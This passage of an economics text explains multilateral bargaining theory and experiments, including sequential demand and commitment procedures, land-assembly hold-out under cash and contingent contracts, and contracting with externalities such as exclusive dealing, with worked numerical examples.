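This game is convex, meaning that a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group within it. For convex games, Eyal Winter's *The demand commitment bargaining and snowballing cooperation* (1994) showed that sequential demands lead to payoffs that approach the Shapley value as the smallest unit of money shrinks.

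Vidal-Puga (2003), in *Bargaining with commitments*, reached the same value with a simpler procedure, based on a game of Schelling's. In that game, two people have until midnight to agree on how to divide $100, and a referee records their latest demands. A turnstile lets either of them leave but not return. If one demands $99 and walks out, the other must choose between $1 and nothing.

In Vidal-Puga's version, any number of parties move in random order. Each party except the last names a price for taking part and cannot change it. The last party decides which of the others to pay and keeps what the resulting group earns after paying them. Those it leaves out get only what they could earn alone.

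If the order is A, B, C, then A asks for 90, because B and C could earn only 10 without it. If A asked for 95, B and C would have only 5 to share, and C would do better to leave A out. B then asks for 10 and C gets nothing. If the order is C, B, A, then C gets 60, B gets 40 and A gets nothing. The first party to commit gets the amount it would add to the total by joining last. Because the order is random, the average payoffs are the Shapley values of 40, 35 and 25, though the shares in any one negotiation may be very unequal.

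When a game isn't convex, Vidal-Puga's procedure can give payoffs that differ from the Shapley value. For example, if a developer needs only one of two plots, the Shapley value gives the developer two thirds of the surplus and each owner a sixth. In Vidal-Puga's procedure, the owners' prices fall to zero and the developer gets everything. That is the only division in the core, the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by breaking away. Vidal-Puga points out that the procedures of Winter and of Dasgupta and Chiu may waste part of the surplus in games that aren't convex. A coalition can close in those procedures before everyone has moved, whereas in Vidal-Puga's every party but the last has to commit and wait.

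This difference reverses the result of the three-party majority game. In Bennett and van Damme's procedure, the first two parties split the surplus. In Vidal-Puga's, B cannot make a deal with A immediately, so both compete for C, and C takes everything. Vidal-Puga's result needs an extra assumption. A gets nothing at any positive price, so it might as well ask for a high one, which B could profitably undercut. Vidal-Puga assumes that indifferent parties choose the lowest price, or that an excluded party pays a small penalty. Under either assumption, A asks for nothing.

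### When backing down gets more expensive

In all these procedures, a demand is either binding or not, so the result depends heavily on who can speak when. Caruana and colleagues instead let every party change its demand as often as it likes before a deadline. The cost of lowering a demand starts at zero and rises until it exceeds the whole surplus. At the deadline, the parties receive their latest demands if these total no more than 1, and nothing otherwise.

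Suppose three parties have 15 weeks to agree. For two of them, lowering a demand after t weeks costs t/10, and for the third it costs twice as much. The three costs add up to 1 after two and a half weeks, when they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Caruana and colleagues prove that, if the parties can revise their demands often enough, they demand these shares at the start and never change them, so nobody pays a concession cost.

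After two and a half weeks, the third party would have to pay more than 0.5 to lower its demand, so a demand of 0.5 is firm from then on, and the others know it. If one of them is asking for too much just before then, it does better to pay slightly less than 0.25 to lower its demand to 0.25 than to end up with nothing. Since the parties can foresee this, they make compatible demands from the beginning.

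This changes several of the earlier results:

- The order of moves no longer matters when parties can revise their demands often. If one party can move only at the start, however, it takes the whole surplus, because its demand is an ultimatum.
- Nobody is excluded, because the deal needs everyone.
- A party that finds it harder to back down gets more, as in Muthoo's two-party model. Caruana and colleagues suggest that slow bureaucracies and shop clerks with no power to change prices may be useful for this reason.
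- Patience reduces a party's share, the opposite of Rubinstein's result. A concession costs money now and brings a gain only at the deadline, so an impatient party is less willing to make one.

Caruana and colleagues admit that rising costs of changing position are hard to justify when the parties only meet for rounds of talks. They apply their model to New York's failed bid for the 2012 Olympics, in which the city, the state, the federal government and private investors had to agree on their contributions by July 2005. Changing plans would have become more expensive as the parties hired architects and scheduled contractors. A party that has little interest in such a project, or finds it very costly to change its position, may be able to commit to contributing nothing.

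The parties in the main model also know each other's concession costs. Caruana and colleagues show, for two parties only, that uncertainty about when each can move makes little difference if both move often. They note that uncertainty about concession costs causes some deals to fail in Crawford's model.

### Demands and offers in the laboratory

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, compared sequential demands with Baron and Ferejohn's procedure. Groups of five students at Ohio State University divided $60 by majority vote. Each session had ten rounds with reshuffled groups, and participants were paid for one round chosen at random. The $60 did not shrink when a group failed to agree.

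In one version, every participant had one vote. In another, one participant had three votes and the other four had one each (an apex game). Each combination of procedure and votes had 30 new participants, and 10 or 15 of them returned for another session. The table gives the average share received by the participant who made the successful proposal or the first demand, in coalitions with no unnecessary members.

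| Who moves first | Procedure | Predicted share | New participants | Returning participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five equals | Offers | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| One of five equals | Demands | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Large party | Offers | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Large party | Demands | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Small party, with large partner | Offers | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Small party, with large partner | Demands | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

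Among equals, theory predicts that a proposer will get 0.27 more under the offer procedure than a first mover gets under the demand procedure. The actual difference was in the predicted direction but only about 0.05, so participants behaved much more similarly under the two sets of rules than predicted. The share of 0.81 for returning large parties comes from only two people.

Demands led to faster agreement. Among new participants with equal votes, 97% of the demand games ended before the players had to start again, compared with 62% of the offer games. But 45% of the demand games needed more than the minimum of three demands, usually because an early mover had asked for too much. In games that took four demands, the excluded participants had asked for an average of 0.54, while members of the winning coalition got an average of 0.29. Many people lowered their demands only after they had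 been excluded.

Proposers in the offer game had good reason to offer each partner more than the equilibrium amount of $12. Participants accepted only about 41% of offers between $12 and $14. Given how people voted, a proposer would earn an average of $14.01 by offering $12 to each of two partners, and $21.80 by offering each $17.57. The average offer was $17.75. When voting, participants cared about their own share and showed almost no concern for those who got nothing.

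Fréchette and colleagues suspected that people resisted giving one large party so much more than anyone else. To test this, they ran a version in which the participant with three votes kept only a third of the payoff, as a party leader might if the rest went to colleagues. In theory this should change nothing, but in the offer game small proposers gave the large party about 0.72 of the surplus when they chose it as a partner, compared with 0.53 before, and they chose it much less often. A sense of a fair minimum seems to have affected the results alongside bargaining power.

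*Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (2004) tested both games in groups of three, for which theory predicts an equal split between two partners in the demand game and two thirds for the proposer in the offer game. Proposers in the offer game got about 55% in two-member coalitions, and demand games often took more than the predicted two steps. When two participants had 45 votes each and the third had 9, proposers with 45 votes got about the same share as when all votes were equal. Any two participants could still win, so the extra votes gave them no extra power.

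These results make it hard to infer from real governments which procedure the parties used. Two studies of how coalition partners divide cabinet posts had reached opposite conclusions from similar data. Warwick and Druckman found that posts were proportional to the seats each party contributed, which fits sequential demands. Ansolabehere and colleagues found an advantage for the party that formed the government, which fits Baron and Ferejohn's model. Fréchette and colleagues ran both analyses on their laboratory data, where they knew the rules. The estimates resembled the field results under either procedure, so neither analysis could identify which rules the participants had followed. Both analyses did identify the rules correctly for simulated players who behaved exactly as the theories predict.

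## Buying from several owners one at a time

A developer who needs several plots of land signs binding contracts with the owners one at a time, and each contract changes the next negotiation. In a demand game, by contrast, each party binds only itself. The project is still worth 100 and still needs every plot. Suppose for now that a plot is worth nothing to its owner unless the developer buys it, that no one loses anything by waiting, and that the two parties in each negotiation split evenly whatever they still have to gain.

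### The price of signing early or late

Suppose there are two owners and the developer uses cash-offer contracts. By the time it reaches the last owner, it has already paid for one plot. The developer cannot recover that payment, so it does not affect the remaining talks. The developer and the last owner bargain over the whole 100 and get 50 each.

The first plot is useless alone, but buying it lets the developer gain 50 from the next negotiation. The developer and the first owner split that 50 equally, so the first owner's price is 25. The developer pays 75 in total and keeps 25.

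With contingent contracts, the first owner's price is no longer sunk. Suppose the developer has promised the first owner p. The last owner's signature brings in 100 but triggers the payment of p, so the developer and the last owner split the remaining 100 − p equally. When the first owner bargains, nobody has yet been promised any of the 100, and the first owner gets half of it. So p is 50, the last owner gets 25, and the developer again keeps 25.

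Under this even split, the first owner gets twice as much as the developer. If p rises by 2, the developer loses only 1, because the last owner's share also falls by 1, so the developer has less reason to resist a high price. If the developer and the first owner made alternating offers, as in Rubinstein's model, and were very patient, they would settle on 50. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same price, because p × (100 − p)/2 is largest when p is 50.

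The same steps work for three owners.

| | Two owners, cash | Two owners, contingent | Three owners, cash | Three owners, contingent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Second owner | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Third owner | – | – | 50 | 12.5 |
| Developer | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Each additional owner halves the developer's share, so with n owners the developer keeps 100/2ⁿ under either type of contract. That is 6.25 with four owners and about 0.1 with ten.

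A developer who keeps so little may never start. Suppose it has to spend 10 on surveys and planning before approaching any owner. With three owners, it expects 12.5 from the negotiations and goes ahead, but with four it expects 6.25 and gives up, although the project would have produced a net gain of 90. In general, a developer facing n owners will not start if the up-front cost exceeds 100/2ⁿ, so with seven owners a cost of 1 is enough to stop it. If the developer instead spends the 10 after buying all the land, the parties in effect bargain over 90, and the owners bear most of the cost through lower prices. With four owners, the developer would then expect about 5.6 and go ahead.

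Cash-offer contracts add an up-front cost when the land has other uses. Suppose there are three owners and each plot is worth 20 to its owner as a field, so a project worth 100 creates a surplus of 40. Once the developer holds two plots, the developer and the last owner have 80 to gain, and each gets half. Buying the second plot is therefore worth 40 to the developer and costs its owner 20, so they split a gain of 20. The first plot is then worth only 10 to the developer, less than its value as a field, so the developer never buys it and the surplus is lost. With contingent contracts, the owners would sell for 40, 30 and 25, and the developer would keep 5. The two contracts gave the developer the same share when the land had no other use, but here the project goes ahead only with contingent contracts.

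### Waiting to be last

So far the order in which owners sell has been fixed. If owners can refuse to deal until others have sold, cash-offer contracts give each of them a reason to hold out, meaning to delay agreement so as to be the last needed party and be paid more. With two owners, the last gets 50 and the first gets 25. With ten, the last still gets 50, but the first gets about 0.1.

*Bargaining order in multilateral bargaining with imperfect compliments* (Maurya, 2018) solves a game of this kind. A buyer makes an offer to one of two sellers. If the seller refuses, the seller makes a counter-offer in the next period. If the buyer refuses that, the buyer moves to the other seller, and can keep alternating between the two indefinitely. Payments are in cash, and the parties lose from delay. The general model allows one of the objects to be useful alone, but the developer's problem is the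 special case in which the developer needs both.

Suppose the project is worth 100 and δ is 0.95. Once the developer has one plot, it plays Rubinstein's game with the remaining owner and makes the next offer. It keeps 51.3 and the owner gets 48.7. The developer receives its 51.3 one period later, so buying the first plot is worth 48.7 to it now.

Now suppose everyone expects owner 1 to sell last, but the developer starts with owner 1. The equilibrium runs as follows.

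1. In period 1, owner 1 compares the developer's offer with 48.7 in period 4, which is worth 41.8 now, and refuses anything lower. Paying 41.8 would leave the developer with 6.9. It does better to wait, so it makes an offer that owner 1 refuses.
2. In period 2, owner 1 asks for more than the developer is willing to pay, and the developer refuses.
3. In period 3, owner 2 sells for 35.6. This owner has no hope of selling last, because owner 1 will not sell first.
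4. In period 4, owner 1 sells for 48.7.

The developer makes 13.1 valued at period 3, or 11.9 valued at the start. The project goes ahead two periods later than it could have, which reduces its value at the start from 95 to 85.7.

The parties' expectations decide which equilibrium occurs, since owner 1 is not inherently better at waiting. With the same δ, there is another equilibrium in which everyone expects owner 2 to sell last, and owner 1 sells immediately for 35.6. In yet another, each owner expects the other to sell if they themselves refuse. Both then demand 41.8 for selling first, and the developer pays it at once and is left with 6.9. Delay arises only when the developer begins with the owner whom everyone expects to hold out.

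The delay equilibrium exists only if δ is above about 0.913. When δ is below about 0.755, owners lose so much by waiting that each would accept a reasonable offer at once. In Rubinstein's two-party game, patience causes no delay.

### More owners, longer delays

Maurya notes that with two owners, permanent disagreement cannot occur and the second sale always directly follows the first. *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information* (Cai, 2000) studies the same kind of negotiation with any number of owners, where one party bargains with the others one at a time using binding cash-offer contracts. Cai described the whole set of equilibria under a mild form of the stationarity restriction. If the parties are patient enough, significant delay can occur, and it lengthens quickly as the number of owners rises. When there are many owners, the parties may never agree, even though everyone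 knows the value of the project and would gain from it.

The simple example suggests why the number of owners matters so much. With two owners, the first plot is worth 50 to the developer, which is just enough to compensate an owner who could have had 50 by waiting. With three owners, the first plot is worth only 25. That is too little to compensate any owner who still hopes to sell last, so the developer can proceed only if some owners give up that hope. Each extra owner halves what the developer can pay the first seller, while the last seller still gets 50.

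In a second paper, *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (2003), Cai let the order of agreements emerge from the bargaining. The developer can move back and forth between owners and play one off against another. Cai found a finite number of Markov perfect equilibria, a kind of stationary equilibrium, and some involve wasteful delay. The longest possible equilibrium delay grows in proportion to the square of the number of players. These results also hold under a somewhat looser Markov restriction and more general assumptions about what partial groups can earn.

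Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009) write in *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* that this second model uses contingent contracts, and that the developer's payoff in it comes arbitrarily close to zero when there are many sellers, as in the halving example. So contingent contracts do not guarantee a quick agreement either.

These results show what can happen. Cai's models also have equilibria with less delay, and they do not predict which equilibrium real parties would reach. Chen and Luo (2008), in *Delay in a bargaining game with contracts*, study a game in which a proposer can use binding cash-offer contracts to turn responders into its agents. Like Cai, they found a stationary equilibrium with delay. But they also showed that, much as in Shaked's three-party game, subgame perfect equilibria can support every efficient division that gives each party at least its disagreement payoff.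 This result weakens the claim that cash contracts make delay unavoidable, but it does not show that the parties would reach an efficient equilibrium.

### A developer who can walk away

In the models so far, the developer deals with one owner at a time and has no other project. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta changed both assumptions. Their developer makes offers to all the remaining owners at once, and in the next period those owners all make counter-offers at once. The developer pays in cash and may abandon the project at the end of any period for an outside option, which can be very small.

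If the developer tries to buy every plot at once, an owner who refuses when all the others accept becomes the last one needed and makes the next offer. With δ at 0.9, that position is worth 47.4 today, so the developer would have to offer every owner at least that much. Buying from two owners would leave it with 5.3, and buying from three would cost more than the project is worth.

When every owner can see all the offers, the outside option solves this problem. With three owners and an outside option of 1, the developer offers everyone nothing. Owners 2 and 3 accept, owner 1 refuses, and in the next period owner 1 asks for 52.6 and gets it. The developer keeps 47.4, and the project goes ahead after one period's delay.

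Owners 2 and 3 accept a price of zero because they would also get nothing by refusing. If owner 2 refused, two plots would be missing and their owners would each demand the full value of the project, so the developer would do better to take its 1 and leave. Owner 1 can refuse safely because the developer would stay and bargain if only one plot were missing.

If the offers are secret, the developer's threat to leave stops working because each owner sees only their own offer. The developer might already have a deal with owner 1, in which case owner 2 would be the last one needed and the developer would not walk away. Each owner therefore holds out for the last owner's price. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta show that negotiations then break down completely, and the developer takes its outside option in the first period.

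The efficient outcome under public offers depends on two owners giving up their land for nothing because they are indifferent. The game has other equilibria, including one with two owners in which the developer abandons the project immediately. The efficient outcome also requires the outside option. According to the published version (2012), the severity of hold-out depends on that option, the visibility of offers, and how much the last owner adds to the project. *Bargaining for Assembly* (Sarkar and Gupta, 2022) restates the result that, without an outside option, the developer gets at most (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the surplus, which is 5.3% when δ is 0.9 and falls to zero as the parties become more patient.

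### Plots the developer can do without

Owners can hold out only if their land is essential to the developer, or nearly so. Menezes and Pitchford (2004), in *A model of seller holdout*, studied two sellers who can stay away from the negotiations, so the order of bargaining depends on who chooses to attend. Hold-out, defined as at least one seller missing the first round, occurs only if the two objects are complementary, meaning worth more together than separately. The more complementary they are, the more likely hold-out becomes and the more surplus it wastes.

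In the even-split example, the incentive to hold out shrinks as each plot becomes more valuable on its own. Suppose the developer can earn 20 from either plot alone and 100 from both. The last owner now adds only 80 and gets 40. The first plot is worth 20 plus the developer's 40 from the last negotiation, so the first owner gets 30. Holding out brings an extra 10 instead of an extra 25. If either plot alone is worth 50, the first owner gets 37.5 and the last gets 25, so both want to sell first. Owners get the same amount selling first or last when either plot alone is worth a third of the whole project. In Maurya's game, where only one of the plots is useful alone, the delay equilibrium disappears once that plot is worth more than a quarter of the total, however patient the parties are.

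Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta found a sharper change when the developer can build a smaller project and doing so ends the game. If the developer can earn more than half the full value with one plot missing, it can get the whole surplus immediately, even when offers are secret. Suppose a project missing one plot is worth 60. The developer offers every owner nothing, and one refuses. If the developer waits, that owner makes the next offer and has no reason to leave the developer more than 60, which it would receive a period later. So the developer builds the smaller project at once and the owner who refused gets nothing, which means that owners who foresee this have nothing to gain by refusing.

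Sarkar and Gupta consider a developer who can choose among several sites. They call an owner critical if every workable combination of plots includes their land. Suppose a road needs three plots in a row. If four plots lie in a line, the owners of the middle two are critical, because any three neighbouring plots include both. If the four plots form a ring, the road can avoid any one of them, so nobody is critical. Sarkar and Gupta show that when the parties are patient, there is an equilibrium in which the developer takes the full surplus within two periods if and only if no owner is critical and at least two combinations tie for the lowest total value to their owners. Both conditions concern competition, which drives prices down much as it does when members undercut each other before a majority vote. The result assumes that owners act separately. In one of Sarkar and Gupta's examples, owners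 who can form coalitions keep part of the surplus.

### Land assembly in the laboratory

Hold-out is hard to measure in real land deals because outsiders don't know what the land is worth to each owner. Economists have therefore studied it mostly in experiments, where they set the values themselves. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) reviewed the earlier experiments in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*. Sellers often asked for more than their property was worth to them, and those who held out earned more. But most deals were eventually completed, often after long negotiations. On average, 9.8% of attempts to assemble land failed, and the rate in individual studies ranged from zero to 59.4%.

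Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions of a bargaining game that varied the procedure, the number of periods and the cost of delay. Holding out was common under every procedure and on average raised the payoff of those who held out. In games with several periods, both sides opened more aggressively than in single-period games, but they eventually reached nearly every possible agreement, so less of the surplus was lost. Both sides bargained less aggressively when delay was costly. In a later study with one to four sellers, *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, the same researchers found that the buyer earned less as the number of sellers rose.

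The experiments give less support to the idea that the last owner gets the most. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011) compared contingent with non-contingent contracts, and simultaneous with sequential bargaining, using one buyer and two sellers. As theory suggests, non-contingent contracts led to more delay and more failed agreements. But in those treatments, when one seller did better than the other, it was the first to bargain. In the even-split example, by contrast, the last owner should get twice as much as the first when payments are in cash. When bargaining was sequential, most sellers said they would rather go first. Swope and colleagues point out that real landowners might behave differently, because the experiment used only two sellers, told everyone the values and imposed no cost for delay.

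*Fairness and Transparency in One-to-Many Bargaining with Complementarity* (Mak and Zwick, 2024) tested the cash-offer case more directly. A buyer could earn $100 from two items but nothing from one, and could not recover the payment for the first item if the second deal failed. The buyer chose which seller to approach, and a seller who refused an offer could make a counter-offer. One seller earned $1 for each period they kept their item, and the other earned $5. The game could end at random after any period, with a 10% chance after the first. In equilibrium, the buyer buys from the $1 seller in the first period and from the $5 seller in the second.

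| | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which both sellers sold | 90% | 40–44% |
| Periods needed for both deals | 2 | 7–9 |
| Price paid to the $1 seller | $16 | $24–30 |
| Price paid to the $5 seller | $74 | $41–43 |
| Buyer's profit when both sold | $10 | $27–35 |

The last four rows include only games in which both sellers sold. The ranges cover two blocks of games and two versions of the experiment. In one version, sellers saw the buyer's negotiations with the other seller, while in the other they learned only whether a deal had been made.

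Over half the games ended without both deals, mainly, it seems, because bargaining was slow. A game with a 10% chance of ending after each period has less than an even chance of reaching the eighth. Prices do not fit the explanation of sellers holding out to be last. A given type of seller got about the same price whether they sold first or second, and participants paid little attention to how many sellers remained. Buyers tended to stay with one seller until they had a deal. Sellers behaved as if they were in an ordinary two-party negotiation, and Mak and Zwick estimated that they regarded about 46% of the value at stake as a fair share. If both sellers insist on nearly half, almost nothing is left for the buyer, so delay is likely even if nobody is trying to be last. The payment for each period of waiting may also have made sellers less eager to agree.

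Buyers can also cause delay. In *Who's Holding Out*, Winn and McCarter found that participants lost 18.8% of the available surplus to delay and failed deals when there was no competition between plots. Much of the loss came from buyers making low offers rather than sellers waiting for a better price. The simple model rules this out because it assumes that both sides know exactly what each plot is worth and agree on how to split the gain.

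### Remedies tried in experiments

Governments often deal with hold-out through eminent domain, the power to take land for a project in return for compensation. The Indian state of West Bengal, for example, used an 1894 law to acquire land for a car factory at Singur. Winn and McCarter found that giving buyers this power did not reduce the total loss, which was 19.4% of the surplus. Buyers and sellers avoided some delay but spent money trying to influence the official price, and buyers sometimes took land that was worth more to its owner. Competition worked better, with a loss of 10.1%. When the buyer could use a substitute plot, even a less valuable one, delay fell by 35.7% and failures almost disappeared. This fits Sarkar and Gupta's finding that an owner's power depends on being critical to the project.

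Contingent contracts performed about as well as eminent domain in an experiment by Kitchens and Roomets (2015), which DeSantis and colleagues describe. A buyer negotiated with four sellers in turn, and everyone knew the values and the agreed prices. In the contingent version, any seller could cancel all the earlier contracts by walking away, leaving each seller with a plot worth $4 and the buyer with nothing. In the eminent domain version, the contracts were not contingent, but the buyer could take a plot by paying a court fee equal to a quarter of the total gains from trade. Participants' gains differed by only 1.5% between the two versions.

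DeSantis and colleagues tested taxes that make it costly to exaggerate the value of one's land. Each group had one buyer and four sellers who did not know each other's values, and some projects were worth less than the land they needed. The buyer had five rounds to reach agreement and lost 5% of their earnings for each round in which a seller refused. Under one tax, a seller who rejected an offer was taxed on the amount offered. Under the other, each seller declared a price, paid tax based on it and had to sell to any buyer who offered that much. The researchers ran 30 negotiations under each rule and 30 with an ordinary property tax. Both new taxes raised the rate of successful assembly by more than half. The declared-price tax also more than doubled the gains from trade, although sellers overstated their values more often under it. The tax on rejected offers increased the gains by 22%,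 which was not statistically significant.

Another remedy is a contract that pays a bonus to owners who sign if too few others do. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2026) tested such contracts in *Breaking Ground*. Under an ordinary contingent contract, an owner who expects the others to refuse gains nothing by signing, because the project will fail anyway, so everyone refusing can be an equilibrium. With a bonus of 2, that owner gets 2 by signing and nothing by refusing, so everyone refusing is no longer an equilibrium. The developer doesn't pay the bonus if the project succeeds.

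The bonus does not remove every reason to refuse. In the experiment, the project needed several owners to sell, and those who kept their land could earn more if enough others sold. Even so, by the second half of the sessions, total sales were 35% higher with the bonus, and groups reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often.

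## Contracts that affect people who have not signed

In the land examples so far, the value of an unsold field did not depend on what the neighbours did. But if a developer buys the plot next door and builds a noisy workshop on it, the field loses value, even though its owner has agreed to nothing. This is an externality, an effect of one pair's contract on the payoff of someone outside the pair.

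Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, brought many such cases into one model. One party, the principal, can trade with each of N agents. The trade with agent i has size xᵢ, which may be a quantity of goods, a number of shares, or simply 1 for a signature and 0 for none. Agent i pays the principal tᵢ, which is negative when the principal is the one who pays. The payoffs are

agent i: uᵢ(x₁, …, x_N) − tᵢ

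principal: f(x₁, …, x_N) + t₁ + … + t_N.

An agent who refuses to sign trades nothing and pays nothing, but the agent's payoff still depends on the other agents' trades. The principal can therefore change this disagreement payoff by signing contracts with other agents.

### When everyone can see the offers

Suppose first that the principal makes a public, binding offer to every agent, and the agents then accept or refuse at the same time. The most that the principal can charge an agent is the difference between what the agent gets by signing and what the agent would get by refusing while the others sign. Adding this up over all the agents gives

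principal's profit = everyone's total payoff − the sum of the agents' disagreement payoffs.

If the disagreement payoffs do not depend on what others sign, the last term is constant, and the principal earns the most by choosing the trades with the largest total payoff. The outcome is then efficient even if the agents who sign affect each other, because the principal has to compensate them for those effects in advance. If the disagreement payoffs depend on the other contracts, the principal gains by lowering them, and may choose trades with a smaller total payoff to do so.

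Suppose two neighbours each own a field worth 20 to them. A developer could build a workshop on either field or both, and each workshop would be worth 15 to it. A workshop next door reduces the value of an unsold field to 5. The fields are worth 40 if nobody builds, while two workshops are worth only 30, so it is efficient to leave both fields alone.

The developer publicly offers each owner slightly more than 5. If each expects the other to sell, each expects only 5 from refusing, so both sell. The developer keeps nearly 20, and each owner ends up about 15 worse off than before. It is also an equilibrium for both owners to refuse, which would avoid this loss. But the developer can rule it out with a tactic economists call "divide and conquer", offering slightly more than 20 to one owner and slightly more than 5 to the other. The first owner sells regardless of what the second does, so the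 second will have a workshop next door and sells too. The developer still keeps almost 5.

The direction of the distortion depends on whether a contract harms or helps the people who refuse.

| Contract | Effect on those who refuse | Result with public offers |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer promises not to deal with a new seller | The new seller may stay away | Too many contracts |
| A raider who would loot a company buys shares | The remaining shares lose value | Too many sales |
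| A worker promises not to join a union | The union is weaker | Too many promises |
| A raider who would run a company better buys shares | The remaining shares gain value | Too few sales |
| A creditor of a struggling firm swaps debt for shares | The firm is more likely to repay the rest | Too few swaps |

Segal proved that this pattern holds when the total payoff depends only on the sum of all the trades and every agent trades in the same units, but it can fail otherwise. In one of his examples, each agent's trade benefits the other, yet the principal trades too much in total, because reducing the trade with one agent makes it worthwhile to expand the trade with the other by a larger amount.

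### Exclusive contracts, one buyer at a time

The first row of the table covers exclusive contracts, which bind customers to buy only from an established seller (the incumbent). These contracts have a long history in competition law. In the 1970s the legal scholars Richard Posner and Robert Bork argued that such contracts could not be a profitable way to keep out a better rival. This is true when there is a single buyer. Suppose that keeping the rival out would let the incumbent charge a higher price, which would earn it 10 and cost the buyer 12. The buyer will not sign for less than 12, but the contract is worth only 10 to the incumbent.

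Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed in 1991 that the argument can break down when there are several buyers, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended their analysis in 2000. In an example adapted from Collard-Wexler (2016), in *Exclusive Dealing*, a rival has to serve at least two of three buyers to cover its cost of entering the market. Two exclusive contracts are therefore enough to keep it out. The incumbent then earns 10 from each buyer, including any who did not sign, and each buyer loses 12. The buyers' total loss of 36 is more than the incumbent's gain of 30, so the incumbent and the buyers together would be better off if the rival entered.

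The incumbent approaches the buyers in turn, once each, and everyone can see who has signed. Backward induction starts with the last buyer.

1. If both earlier buyers have signed, the rival will stay out anyway, and buyer 3 signs for almost nothing. If neither has signed, the rival will enter anyway. Signing would then cost buyer 3 12 and bring the incumbent only 10, so there is no deal. If exactly one has signed, buyer 3 decides whether the rival enters and asks for 12. The incumbent pays it, because its earnings rise from 10 to 30.
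2. If buyer 1 has signed, buyer 2 knows that a refusal would only lead the incumbent to pay buyer 3 12. The rival would stay out either way, so buyer 2 signs for almost nothing. If buyer 1 has refused, buyer 2 can bring the rival in by refusing too, and asks for 12. The incumbent pays, since 12 for buyer 2 and 12 for buyer 3 come to 24, which is less than 30.
3. Buyer 1 can therefore see that the rival will stay out whether or not buyer 1 signs, and signs for almost nothing.

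The incumbent gets the first two signatures almost free and earns nearly 30. It would have been willing to pay 24, but it never has to. Buyer 1 is in a weak position because the incumbent can buy the other two signatures instead. In the land-assembly examples, by contrast, the developer needed every plot, so no owner's signature could replace another's and the last owner was in a strong position.

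The order in which the incumbent approaches buyers matters most when its earnings are lower. If it makes simultaneous offers and the buyers can coordinate on refusing when that is better for them, it has to pay two of them 12 each, and the third then signs without payment.

| Incumbent's earnings per buyer | Offers to all at once | Offers in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pays 24 and keeps 6 | Pays almost nothing and keeps 30 |
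| 7 | The rival enters | Pays the first buyer 12 and keeps 9 |
| 5 | The rival enters | The rival enters |

In the middle row, the incumbent could not afford to pay both buyers 2 and 3 if buyer 1 refused, because 24 is more than 21. Buyer 1's refusal would bring the rival in, so buyer 1 gets full compensation. Once buyer 1 has signed, the incumbent needs only one more signature, for which it would pay 12 to gain 14. Either remaining buyer could supply it, so buyer 2 signs for nothing. Segal and Whinston found that, in general, the incumbent fully compensates the first buyers, if it has to compensate any, and then signs the rest for nothing.

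### When one buyer is too big to replace

Real buyers differ in size, and this can reverse the comparison between the two procedures. Chen and Zápal (2022), in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, consider markets with a buyer so large that the incumbent cannot keep the rival out without that buyer's signature. One of their cases has two buyers of size 1 and one of size 3, and the incumbent needs contracts with buyers whose sizes total at least 3. Suppose again that, per unit of size, the loss is 12 and the incumbent's profit is 10.

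With simultaneous offers, the incumbent keeps the rival out by paying the large buyer 36, which leaves it 14 of the 50 it earns from the whole market. If the incumbent makes offers in turn, it does better by approaching the small buyers first. A small buyer who refuses gains nothing, because the incumbent would then find it worthwhile to pay the large buyer 36 and keep the rival out. This holds even if the other small buyer has already signed, since the large buyer's contract would still bring the incumbent 30 from the large buyer and 10 from the small buyer who refused, which is more than 36. Both small buyers therefore sign without being paid.

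The incumbent now has no reason to sign the large buyer, since it would pay 36 to gain 30. The rival enters and serves the large buyer. The incumbent keeps 20 from the small buyers, who have lost 24 between them. Nobody is worse off than with simultaneous offers, and the incumbent and the rival are better off. But a competition authority that looked only at whether the rival had entered would miss the harm to the small buyers.

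*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley 2000), a reply to Segal and Whinston, stresses that a firm normally cannot use contracts to exclude a rival profitably, because the contracts cost too much, and that the paper's own result holds only under limited conditions. In the example, one such condition is that the rival must serve several customers to break even. Collard-Wexler mentions Intel's exclusive deals with the computer maker Dell, which excluded the rival chip maker AMD, but adds that economists have little empirical evidence about the effects of such policies.

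### Good terms first, poor terms later

A principal who can choose between simultaneous and sequential offers may want to use both. In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) study agents who do better without a contract when more of the other agents are also unsigned. Genicot and Ray rule out coordination failure, so the principal cannot profit from agents who sign only because each fears that the rest will.

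Suppose a large trading company offers binding supply contracts to three farmers. Farmers without a contract sell at a village market, which works well only if enough of them use it. Each farmer at the market earns 10 if all three sell there, 6 if two do, and 2 if only one does. Each contract is worth 7 to the company before it pays the farmer, and the company can approach each farmer only once.

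If the first farmer refuses, the company gives up, because the other two contracts would cost it 16 and are worth 14. The second farmer would ask for 10, since another refusal would leave the whole market intact, and the third would then ask for 6. The first farmer can therefore be sure of 10 by refusing, so the company has to pay the first farmer 10.

After the first farmer signs, the second would be left with only 2 by refusing, because the company could still sign the third for 6 and leave the second alone in the market. So the second farmer signs for 2, and the third, now alone, does the same. The company pays the three farmers 14 in total and keeps 7. Signing all three simultaneously would have cost 18, because the company would have had to offer 10 to one, 6 to another and 2 to the last. If nobody had signed, the farmers would have had 30 between them.

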